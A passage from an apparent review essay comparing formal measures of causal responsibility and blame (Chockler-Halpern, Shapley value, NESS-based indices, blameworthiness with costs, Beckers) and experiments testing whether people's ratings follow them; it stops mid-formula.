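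The doctor's degree of blame may be high relative to what she should have believed. A lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented, and that she should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Suppose the drug kills everyone with high blood pressure, and that 30% of her patients have it. Her degree of blame is 0.3 relative to what she would have believed if she had read the literature but not tested this patient. It is 1 if she had also tested him. Her degree of blame therefore depends on how much we expect a doctor to find out. Halpern says that the definition doesn't specify which epistemic state to use, and he and Chockler leave it to the lawyer to persuade the court.

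Chockler and Halpern say the doctor's degree of blame is likely to be higher relative to her beliefs after the patient's death than relative to her beliefs before it, because she now thinks it more likely that the drug can kill. This is true if she already had some suspicion. If she gave a 1% chance to the drug killing the patient and a 1% chance to his dying of something else, his death raises her degree of blame from 1/100 to 1/2. But the doctor in their example had not considered that the drug could kill, and the usual rule for updating probabilities on new evidence cannot raise a probability of 0. She has to add a new causal model to her set, and the definition of blame gives no rule for doing so.

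Chockler and Halpern, citing Hart and Honoré, report that different legal theories have treated each of these three states as relevant to responsibility. They connect the agent's actual beliefs with intent, and Halpern suggests that what the agent should have believed may be more appropriate for assessing liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a related choice in a theory that was long orthodox in German civil law. Under this theory, an act causes a harm only if it substantially raised the probability of that harm. Suppose someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane and dies when it crashes. On the information available at the time, the delay hardly changed the passenger's chance of dying, so it was not a cause in this sense. Someone who knew the later plane was faulty would assess the probability very differently. According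 to the encyclopedia, whether to include information the agent lacked is inevitably a matter of policy.

If blame always depended on the agent's actual beliefs, people could escape it by being careless about what they believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a man who drives after several bottles of beer, honestly thinking an accident unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. They argue against using his own probability, as they do for a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings. But more accurate beliefs would not raise the driver's degree of blame much under Chockler and Halpern's definition. If drives like his kill someone once in a thousand trips, his degree of blame before setting out is at most 1/1000, even if he knows the statistics. It approaches 1 only if one uses what he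 knew after the accident, and then an equally drunk driver who got home safely has a degree of blame of 0.

The doctor who never thought of the side effect has the same degree of blame as one who considered it and confidently dismissed it, because a situation missing from K and a situation with probability 0 both contribute nothing. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) treats a similar pair of cases the same way, using a logic of ignorance instead of probabilities. In its example, a man who gives his daughter a poisoned chocolate bar is fully excused if he disbelieves that it is poisoned or if the possibility never occurred to him. He has no excuse if he has heard that the bar is poisoned and knows nothing that contradicts the report. He is then blameworthy for giving it to her even if the report was false. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, a man who believes such a report and hands over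 a harmless bar has a high degree of blame for poisoning his daughter and a degree of responsibility of 0.

### Intention and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern say that an agent's epistemic state partly captures intention. If the child with the gun didn't think that pulling the trigger could kill his father, he can't have intended to kill him. But one can foresee an outcome without intending it. If two marksmen each think that all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, both have a degree of blame of 1/10, even if one hopes his rifle holds the bullet and the other hopes his holds a blank. Chockler and Halpern say that distinguishing between them would require a more detailed model of motivation and preferences.

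The definition also ignores how good or burdensome the agent's alternatives were. Suppose two surgeons each perform an operation that they think has a one in five chance of killing the patient. One operates because nothing else could save the patient, the other even though a safe drug would have worked as well. If each surgeon's decision is pivotal whenever the patient dies, both have a degree of blame of 1/5 for the death. Most people would blame the second surgeon far more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later measure of blameworthiness compares an act with its alternatives and takes into account how burdensome those alternatives are.

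## Which other formal measures are there, and where do they disagree?

Suppose a committee has four members. A has two votes, and B, C and D have one each. A policy needs three votes to pass. Everyone votes yes, so it passes with five.

A's degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed to make A's vote pivotal. As things stand, the policy would still get three votes without A. If B votes no, the policy gets four votes with A and two without, so one change is enough and A's degree is 1/2. B is pivotal when the other three members cast exactly two votes. They actually cast four, and changing A's vote removes two at once, so B's degree is also 1/2, as are C's and D's. A's double vote doesn't affect A's degree, which would also be 1/2 with a single vote.

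The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does separate A from the others. Imagine that the members join the yes side one at a time in a random order, and that whoever brings the total to three gets the credit. A gets it when joining second or third, but not when joining first or last. That is half of the 24 possible orders, so A's value is 1/2. B gets it when only A has joined before (two orders) or when only C and D have (two orders), so B's value is 4/24, or 1/6, and so are C's and D's. In general, person i's Shapley value is

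Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out i, n is the number of people, and v(S) is what the group S is worth. Here v(S) is 1 if S has at least three votes and 0 otherwise.

The formula 1/(k+1) measures how far the result was from depending on one person, and Chockler and Halpern concede that a name reflecting this might have suited it better than "responsibility". The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so it suits splitting a bill. For unequal contributions, Chockler and Halpern propose putting weights on the variables, which gives A a degree of 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3, and each of the others 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3. These degrees match the two-to-one ratio of votes, but they add up to 5/3. The Shapley ratio is three to one, because A can pass the policy with any one colleague, while B needs either A or both of the others.

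### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, also want shares that add up to 1. They point out that 1/(k+1) does not measure an act's share in bringing about an outcome. They start from the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and two would have been enough. No walker was necessary for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair that was sufficient for it.

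One might object that causing something is like being pregnant, in that it doesn't come in degrees. Braham and van Hees accept this for any single sufficient set, in which an act is either necessary or not. But an act can be necessary in more sets than another act is, and we can count the sets. (Not everyone takes degrees of causation for granted. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, take up the claim that there are any.) The index is

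β = (sufficient sets in which the person's act is necessary) / (the sum of these counts over everyone),

where the sets contain only acts that people actually performed.

In the opening vote, A is necessary in six sufficient sets, three with one colleague and three with two. A is not necessary in the set of all four, because B, C and D have enough votes without A. B is necessary in two sets, {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and C and D are likewise necessary in two each. The counts add up to 12, so A gets 6/12 and the others 2/12 each, the same as their Shapley values. In simple votes the index corresponds to the normalised Banzhaf index, an established measure of voting power.

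The Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ, as in one of Braham and van Hees's examples. In a committee of five, a proposal passes if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it.

| Measure | First member | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Counting only minimal sufficient sets | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Counting all sufficient sets (β) | 11/23 | 3/23 |
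| Shapley value | 3/5 | 1/10 |

A minimal sufficient set is one that stops being sufficient if any member is removed. Lawyers and philosophers usually apply the NESS test only to such sets, but in this example that gives the first member the smallest share, even though that member can do alone what takes three of the others. Braham and van Hees therefore count all sufficient sets. The formula 1/(k+1) again gives every member the same value, since two changes make any of them pivotal.

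The Shapley value favours the first member more than β does because it gives every order of joining the same weight, while β gives every set the same weight. Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value because one of its original axioms, additivity, requires a member's value in a combination of two games to equal the sum of that member's values in the separate games. Combining two games creates a new causal structure, and they see no reason why causal contributions in it should be sums of the old ones.

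The index addresses two of the complaints about 1/(k+1). It reflects how many people voted for the winner, so a voter in a 1–0 election gets 1 and a winning voter in a 100–99 election gets 1/100. It also reflects quantities, because Braham and van Hees divide each contribution into equal units and treat every unit as a separate act. If one firm dumps two litres of toxin into a river, another dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish, there are five half-litre units, any two of which suffice. The firms get 4/5 and 1/5. If the porch holding 900 and 100 pounds of garbage needs the full 1,000 pounds to collapse, the method gives 9/10 and 1/10. Chockler and Halpern's weights could not help in that case. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) instead keeps the idea of a smallest cause but adds a measure of distance between values,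 so that changes of different sizes need not count equally.

The drawback of shares is that they don't show whether anyone was pivotal. If all eleven members of a committee vote yes, each gets 1/11, whether the policy needed six votes or eleven. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each member's degree of responsibility would be 1/6 if the policy needed six votes and 1 if it needed eleven. Similarly, two people who turn their keys to launch a missile get 1/2 each, though either could have prevented the launch.

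Braham and van Hees can reply that their index measures causal contribution, and that someone can be a partial cause and still bear full responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose order would have prevailed, stays silent. The index assigns the two officers equal shares, but Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible.

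### Comparing an act with its alternatives

The silent officer had an easy alternative, which neither 1/(k+1) nor a share of causation takes into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends directly on alternatives. For an act a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

where the probabilities come from the epistemic state one chooses to use. If c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the acts to the agent, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

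δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N.

The agent's overall degree is the highest value this takes for any alternative. N is a constant larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes the costs matter less.

This separates the two surgeons whose operations each had a one in five chance of killing the patient. The first surgeon's patient would certainly have died without the operation, so operating did not raise the probability of death and δ is 0. The second surgeon could have used a safe drug, so δ is 1/5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a case about cost, in which Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, and if we put the cost of Bob's life at 90, his blameworthiness for Tom's death is 0.1 when N is 100 but 0.91 when N is 1,000. They say that N should depend on the situation and that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, so we still have to decide how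 much cost should reduce blame.

The measure also applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would lower only the sixth person's chance of dying, to 0.2. If pulling the lever is no more costly than leaving it alone, leaving it alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

The formula does not work for praise, however. If Bob could have shot Tom and didn't, the formula makes him fully "blameworthy" for Tom's being alive, but it would be odd to praise him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define praiseworthiness separately. They compare the act with a default, such as doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the good outcome.

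A more serious problem arises when several people's acts overdetermine a bad outcome. For example, Jack votes for a bad policy that needs only one yes vote, and he thinks Bill will also vote yes with probability q. Voting no would have lowered the policy's probability of passing from 1 to q, so Jack's blameworthiness is 1 − q if voting no is no worse for him in other ways. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives him a degree of blame of 1 − q/2. If Jack and Bill are each certain that the other will vote yes, each has a degree of blame of 1/2 but a blameworthiness of 0, even though both voted for the policy.

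Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise this problem. They find it disconcerting that if every fisherman at a lake rightly expects the others to overfish, each has a blameworthiness close to 0 when the fish die out. They are more willing to accept a value of 0 when there is a single agent. Suppose Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. If that was certain, they think it reasonable that Jones is not blameworthy for the result, though they add that nobody could be certain of it. The point about certainty is a fair reply in Jones's case, but it doesn't help with the fishermen, whose expectations about each other were correct.

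### Blaming the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*) respond to the fishermen's case by calculating the group's blameworthiness and then dividing it among the members. In their version, 100 fishermen all overfish, though ten would have been enough to destroy the stock.

A group's blameworthiness has the same form as an individual's, but instead of comparing two acts, it compares the probability of the outcome as things stood with its probability under some arrangement the group could have brought about, such as fines or sensors on the boats. The discount for cost covers the effort of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, that effort may be so great that even the whole group's blameworthiness is close to 0. An individual's degree of blameworthiness is then their Shapley value, where v(S) is the blameworthiness of the group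 S.

If coordinating would have been free and certain to save the stock, the group's blameworthiness is 1 and each fisherman's is 1/100. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/91, since 91 of them would have had to hold back. The two results are very close, and both seem more sensible than 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern also analyze a committee of seven in which a good bill needs four yes votes and fails because five members vote no. In their basic case, a member thinks each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes. She believes that n members working together could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost 2,000. Each of the other rows changes one thing about this case.

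| Member | Whole group | This member |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case, votes no | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes is still partly to blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. When pressure is less effective, the group's blameworthiness falls but the member's rises slightly, because her own vote matters more when the group has fewer good options. Each row uses one member's beliefs and costs for the whole calculation, so the numbers in the last column are not shares of a single total. To divide one total among the seven, we would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

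### Must all the blame go to someone?

Friedenberg and Halpern justify using the Shapley value with three conditions. Efficiency requires that the members' blame add up to the group's. Symmetry requires that swapping people's names make no difference. Strong monotonicity requires that if a person contributes at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one scenario as in another, they get at least as much blame in the first. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. This argument does not assume additivity, so Braham and van Hees's objection to that axiom does not undermine it.

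A different objection is that the conditions determine how to divide blame once we know v, the worth of each group, but not how to choose v. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) makes this point about databases, arguing that Shapley's axioms do not single out one reasonable measure of how responsible each stored fact is for the answer to a query. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) compares Shapley-based measures that meet the same conditions but can give different numbers.

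We can see this in the opening vote. Suppose a group's worth is the number of minimal sufficient sets it contains, instead of 1 if it can pass the policy and 0 if it can't. There are four such sets: {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, C, D}. The Shapley value divides each set's worth equally among its members, so A gets 3/2 out of a total of 4. A's share falls from 1/2 to 3/8, although the method of division is the same.

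Efficiency, the requirement to divide all of a group's blame among its members, can also be disputed. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient has a definite share of it. Cooper would presumably therefore reject efficiency.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives each of the two people who launch the missile a blameworthiness of 1 if each is certain that the other will turn the key and would lose nothing by refusing. The pair also has a blameworthiness of 1, which Friedenberg and Halpern's method splits into 1/2 for each person. As with responsibility, it is hard to see why one person's involvement should halve the other's blame. In American law, one wrongdoer can owe the full damages, which might seem to support this objection.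 Friedenberg and Halpern reply that courts consider more than blameworthiness when they impose penalties, and that shares matter when the person who paid tries to recover money from the others.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes full allocation one of four conditions for assigning responsibility in groups of people and AI agents, and derives an impossibility theorem from them. Another condition limits each agent's responsibility to how well that agent could foresee the outcome. These two conditions can conflict. If three agents each have a limit of 0.2, they can bear at most 0.6 between them, which leaves 0.4 unallocated.

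A measure can assign some of the responsibility to background causes instead of dividing all of it among the agents. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) divides responsibility for a harm between two risk factors and leaves the rest to background causes, averaging over the ways in which the factors might have affected the person. This suggests an answer to the problem of the two farmers whose joint spraying causes extra colds, and who together paid twice the harm they had done. If 2/3 of the $300 cost of a cold is assigned to background causes and the farmers split the rest equally, each pays $50, and the total of $100 equals the harm.

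Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also leave out what nobody could have prevented. In their example, two autonomous cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes and they collide. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second would have failed with probability 0.6. Either car's stopping would have prevented the crash. They set v(S) to the probability of a crash if the cars in S act as they did and the others do their best to avoid it. This is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for neither. The Shapley values are therefore

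- first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' Shapley values add up to 0.88, because there was a 0.12 risk of a crash even if both cars braked. The first car gets more because it was better able to stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, with costs ignored, ranks the cars the same way but gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The results differ because their measure counts the 0.32 probability that both cars could have stopped in full for each car, while the Shapley value splits it between them.

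### Requiring both a cause and a belief

Chockler and Halpern's two measures can come apart, as they do for the marksman who unknowingly fires a blank and has some blame but no responsibility. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines causation and belief in one definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if the act caused it and the agent believed that another act would have been better in one of two ways:

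1. It would have made the outcome less likely.
2. It would have left the outcome equally likely but been less likely to cause it.

The marksman with the blank is therefore not responsible, whatever he believed.

The order of the two conditions on belief matters. In their 2012 theory of moral responsibility, Braham and van Hees require only that the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. Beckers objects with a case in which two assassins each control a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn his on, and turns on his own. Because of the wiring, leaving his switch off would also have helped cause the explosion if the first switch was on. Turning it on therefore has a 0.4 chance of causing the explosion, and leaving it off has a 0.6 chance. He has minimised the probability of being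 a cause but raised the probability of the explosion from 0.6 to 1, and he is surely responsible when the bomb goes off.

The second condition covers the cases that trouble Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will kill the prisoner cannot make the death less likely, but he can avoid causing it. Beckers considers it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible if every member reasoned that he could not make the death less likely.

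For the causal part, Beckers uses a modified NESS test. The act must NESS-cause the outcome along some chain of events, and there must be an alternative act that would not have NESS-caused it along the same chain or part of it. This test disagrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition in a variant of the case in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. In the variant, C shoots only because B doesn't. A's loading of the gun still seems irrelevant to the death, and it fails Beckers's test. But all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition now count it as a cause or part of one, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If B had shot, C would not have, and the prisoner's life would have depended on whether the gun was loaded.

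Beckers also discusses an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader and an obedient follower shoot someone together and either shot alone would have been fatal. Halpern's 2015 definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the follower would not have shot if the leader had not. Beckers's test counts both as causes. Chockler and Halpern's original definition does too, with a degree of 1 for the leader and 1/2 for the follower, so the problem comes from the 2015 revision.

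Beckers's degree of responsibility is 0 for someone who is not responsible. Otherwise it is

d = (increase in the probability of the outcome) + α · (increase in the probability of causing it).

The measure compares the agent's act with the best alternative, which is the act that makes the outcome least likely. If several acts tie, the best is the one least likely to cause the outcome. If the second term is negative, it counts as 0. The constant α sets how much the probability of causing the outcome matters.

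The table shows the score each measure gives Jack if he and Bill both vote for the bad policy. As before, Jack thought Bill would vote yes with probability q. All the scores use Jack's beliefs and assume that voting no and coordinating with Bill have zero cost.

| Measure | One yes is enough | Both must vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, degree of blame | 1 − q/2 | q |
| Braham and van Hees, β | 1/2 | 1/2 |
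| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 1 − q | q |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | 1 − q/2 | q/2 |
| Beckers | 1 − q + α | q(1 + α) |

As Jack becomes more confident that Bill will vote yes, every measure except β, which ignores beliefs, falls if one vote is enough and rises if both are needed. The measures disagree most when Jack is certain. Friedenberg and Halpern's method then gives him 1/2 under both rules. Requiring both votes instead of one doubles Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame and raises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure from 0 to 1.

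Under Beckers's definition, if Jack is certain that Bill will vote yes, Jack's degree of responsibility is α when one vote is enough and 1 + α when both are needed, so the degree can exceed 1. Beckers does not say how large α should be. The definition does not clear everyone of responsibility when an outcome is overdetermined, but a voter who was sure that a candidate would win whichever way he voted has the same degree, α, after a 7–4 victory as after an 11–0 victory. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives 1/2 for the first and 1/6 for the second.

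## Do people's ratings of teammates follow the number of changes?

Chockler and Halpern defend the formula 1/(k+1) on the grounds that it captures our intuitions about examples well. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, were the first to test whether other people's ratings of responsibility follow the formula, a psychological hypothesis called the structural model.

### The triangle game

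Sixty-nine people each played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, including large triangles made up of smaller ones. They typed an answer, saw the correct number and learned whether their team had won. They then saw a table of all four players' answers and used sliders to rate, from 0 to 10, how responsible each player (including themselves) was for the result.

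Call the difference between a player's answer and the correct number the player's error. Each participant played under one of three rules, chosen at random:

- Sum: the team loses if the four errors add up to more than 6.
- Least: the team loses if the least accurate player's error is more than 2.
- Most: the team wins only if the most accurate player is exactly right.

The least rule makes the game a conjunctive task, since everyone has to be accurate enough, and the most rule makes it a disjunctive task. (Later papers call these two rules "min" and "max", but disagree about which is which.)

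Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three models. The matching model depends only on each player's own error, not on the rule. It predicts a rating equal to the error after a loss and 10 minus the error after a win. The simple counterfactual model gives 10 to anyone who could have changed the result by answering differently and 0 to everyone else. The structural model gives 10/(k+1) to anyone whose answer was a cause of the result. None of the models has parameters to fit to the data.

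One of their examples is a round played under the least rule, which the team lost:

| Model | John (error 4) | Toby (error 3) | Mark (error 2) | Kathy (error 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Simple counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby were both over the limit of 2, so neither could have prevented the loss alone, and the simple counterfactual model assigns no responsibility to anyone. Under the structural model, Toby becomes pivotal if John's error drops to 2 or less. That counts as one change, whatever its size, so k = 1 and Toby gets half of 10. The same goes for John. Kathy and Mark get 0 because their answers did not cause the loss. Kathy's error was 1, so the team could lose only if someone else was over the limit, and then no answer from Kathy would help.

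The same four errors lead to different predictions under the other rules. Under the sum rule, the errors add up to 10, 4 too many. John could have saved the round by answering correctly, so the structural model gives him 10. Each of the others could have done so only after one teammate's answer changed, so they get 5 each. Under the most rule, the team loses because nobody was exactly right, and any of them could have saved the round, so all four get 10. The matching model makes the same predictions under every rule.

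People's ratings depended on the rule, since the relation between a player's error and the player's rating differed significantly between the three groups, for both wins and losses. Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each participant's 40 ratings with each model's predictions. The median correlation was 0.61 for the structural model, 0.46 for the simple counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. The structural model was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the matching model for the other 17. The test statistic comparing the structural and simple counterfactual models implies that at most one person's ratings correlated better with the simple model. People evidently hold someone like Toby responsible even though he could not have changed the result by himself.

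Still, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a person's ratings. The size of the errors accounts for some of the rest. Lagnado and colleagues point out that under the least rule, a player with an error of 4 got more blame for a loss than a player with an error of 3, although both errors were over the limit and the difference did not affect the result.

Counting points instead of players could explain only part of this. Lagnado and colleagues note that the structural model allows either unit. Toby becomes pivotal if John improves by two points, and John becomes pivotal if Toby improves by one, so Toby's degree of responsibility would be 1/3 and John's 1/2, which is the right order. But people also gave more blame for larger errors when the team lost under the most rule, where everyone is already pivotal and k is therefore 0 in either unit.

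### Sharing the blame

A simpler explanation could account for much of the structural model's success. Suppose m players are over the limit under the least rule. The other m − 1 must change before any one of them is pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/m. But someone who just divided the blame equally among those who failed, without considering what might have happened, would also give each of them 1/m. The same is true of credit for a win under the most rule. Psychologists call this kind of sharing diffusion of responsibility.

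The two explanations differ for a loss under the "most" rule, where the structural model makes each of the four players fully responsible and equal sharing gives each 1/4. But Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not include equal sharing among their models, so their comparison doesn't rule it out.

Alternatively, people may have been judging how hard the task was. All four players counted the same triangles, so if three of them got it badly wrong, the diagram was probably difficult, and it seems unfair to blame any one of them much. A player who was the only one to get it wrong has less of an excuse. Blame would then fall as more players failed, even if people never thought about who was pivotal.

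Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, saw that these explanations are hard to separate when every player has the same role, so they designed teams in which the roles differed.

### Substitutes and complements

Two teammates are substitutes if the success of either makes the other's unnecessary. They are complements if the team needs both to succeed. Suppose the team has lost and A is one of the players who failed. If a substitute of A's succeeds, A is further from being pivotal, so the structural model predicts less blame for A. If a complement succeeds, A is closer to being pivotal, so the model predicts more. Equal sharing predicts that A's blame rises by the same amount whichever teammate succeeds, because one fewer person shares it.

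The first team has four players. It wins if A or B succeeds, and C succeeds, and D succeeds. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, the result is

min(max(A, B), C, D).

B is A's substitute, and C and D are A's complements. If D fails, the team loses no matter what the others do, so the experimenters could vary B's and C's results without making A pivotal.

In Experiment 1, 83 education students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about a television cooking contest. Four chefs had to produce a meal with at least one good starter, a good main dish and a good dessert. Chefs A and B each made a starter, C made the main dish and D made the dessert. They had drawn lots for the dishes, so nobody could be blamed for choosing the wrong one. The students rated how much each chef was to blame, on a seven-point scale, in three cases: all four dishes were bad, only C's was good, or only B's was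 good.

Experiment 2 used the same team structure with a different task and different people. Sixty-one psychology students at University College London played a game that involved clicking on a dot, which jumped to a new place after each click. They then rated the blame of players in an imaginary team from 0 to 10. Just before this, for a separate study, they had judged the criticality of players in various teams, which is how important a person's contribution is to success, as judged before anyone acts. This may have made them more attentive to the team's structure. In both experiments, participants judged a team they did not belong to, so they could not go easy on themselves, as players of the triangle game might have.

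The structural model's predictions for A follow from counting changes:

- If all four fail, C and D must both succeed before A is pivotal. So k = 2 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.
- If only B succeeds, C and D must succeed and B must fail, because otherwise B's success would make A's unnecessary. So k = 3 and the degree is 1/4.
- If only C succeeds, D must succeed too. So k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
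- If C and D both succeed, A is already pivotal. So k = 0 and the degree is 1.

The table sets these beside equal sharing and the average blame people gave A.

| Who succeeded | Structural model | Equal sharing | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | not asked | 6.95 |

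In both experiments, A got more blame when C succeeded than when B did. Equal sharing predicts no difference, because three players failed in each case. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the difference either, since one success out of four is the same evidence of difficulty whoever succeeds. Equal sharing also predicts that A will get more blame when B succeeds than when everyone fails, but A got significantly less in both experiments. These results are good evidence that people pay attention to how the players' contributions combine.

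The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. The formula predicts more blame for A when C succeeded than when everyone failed, but A's blame didn't differ significantly between these cases in either experiment. Equal sharing also predicts a rise here, so it does no better. A got significantly more blame only when C and D both succeeded, which made A pivotal.

The structural model also gets the sizes of the changes wrong. When everyone fails, A's degree of responsibility in the model is 1/3. It drops slightly, to 1/4, if B succeeds, and rises much more, to 1, if C and D succeed. In Experiment 2, the drop in people's ratings (2.06 points) was larger than the rise (1.20 points).

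### Was A's failure a cause?

Another problem with the prediction of 1/4 is that it depends on which version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of cause one uses. Zultan and colleagues count how many other results must change to make a player pivotal, and they do this for anyone who failed when the team lost, without separately checking that the player's failure was a cause of the loss. Skipping this check usually makes no difference, but it does when B succeeds.

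In that case, B succeeds and A, C and D fail. Under the definition Chockler and Halpern used in 2004, we can put A and the team's result in group Z, and B, C and D in group W, whose values we may change. The contingency is that B fails while C and D succeed.

Part (a) of AC2 requires that the team win under this contingency if A succeeds. It does, since min(max(1, 0), 1, 1) = 1.

Part (b) requires that the team still lose under the same contingency if A fails. The team does lose, since min(max(0, 0), 1, 1) = 0, and resetting the team's result to its actual value of 0 doesn't change this.

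A's failure is therefore a cause of the loss. The contingency changes three variables, the fewest possible, because A is pivotal only when B fails and both C and D succeed. So k = 3, and A's degree of responsibility is 1/4.

The stricter part (b) of the 2005 revision also requires the team to lose if only some of these changes happen. Suppose we let C and D succeed but keep B's actual success. The result is min(max(0, 1), 1, 1) = 1, so the team wins even though A failed, which violates the condition. Every contingency that makes A pivotal needs the same three changes, so under the 2005 revision A's failure is not a cause of the loss, and A's degree of responsibility is 0.

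The result is the same under the 2015 modification. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under that version is also a cause under both earlier ones, so A's failure cannot even be part of a cause. The other three predictions for A are the same under all three versions.

The revised answer seems right for the cooking contest. The meal needed one good starter and had one, but it lacked a good main dish and a good dessert. If the chefs had made those, A's bad starter would not have mattered. The case is much like that of the person who loads a gun that nobody fires.

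Even the 2004 definition gives 1/4 only if the model has no variable for whether at least one starter was good. If we add one, its actual value is 1 because B's starter was good. Part (b) requires that the team still lose when we reset this variable to its actual value, but the team then has a good starter, main dish and dessert, so it wins. A's failure is therefore no longer a cause, and its degree of responsibility falls to 0. The variable is a natural one to include, since the story the students read listed "at least one starter is successful" as one of the three conditions for winning.

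It's not clear that 0 is a worse prediction than 1/4. With 0, A's responsibility drops much more when B succeeds, from 1/3 to 0, which better matches the large drop in the ratings. Across the four averages for A in Experiment 2, replacing 1/4 with 0 raises the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.82 to 0.94. On the other hand, people gave A an average of 3.69 out of 10, which is a lot of blame for someone whose failure had nothing to do with the loss. Perhaps people give some blame to anyone who performs badly, then adjust it for the effect on the team. This would also help explain why larger errors drew more blame in the triangle game. But we can't learn much from only four averages about which definition people's judgments follow.

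### Counting the ways to become pivotal

In the first two experiments, people also blamed C and D more than A and B when all four players failed. The structural model doesn't predict this difference, because each player needs two changes to become pivotal and so has the same degree of responsibility, 1/3. D also got more blame than A when only C succeeded (6.09 against 5.43 in Experiment 1, and 7.07 against 6.00 in Experiment 2), although each needed just one change to become pivotal.

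Zultan and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to the number of ways to make someone pivotal, as well as to the number of changes the shortest way takes. If everyone fails, only one pair of changes makes A pivotal (C and D succeed), but two pairs make C pivotal (D and A succeed, or D and B succeed).

They illustrate the idea with a salsa team. Alice, Bob, Chuck and Dan are due to dance in a competition, and the team can take part if Alice and at least one of her three partners turn up. None of them does. Alice would have been pivotal if any one of the partners had come, so k = 1 for her. Bob, Chuck and Dan would each have been pivotal if Alice had come, so k = 1 for them too. All four therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Yet it seems natural to blame Alice most, since the team could have managed without any particular partner but not without her.

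Their multiple-paths measure builds this in. A path is a set of changes to other people's results that makes the person pivotal, and it counts only if it includes no unnecessary changes. If there are several paths, with lengths n₁, n₂ and so on, one combines them into a single equivalent number of changes,

k* = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

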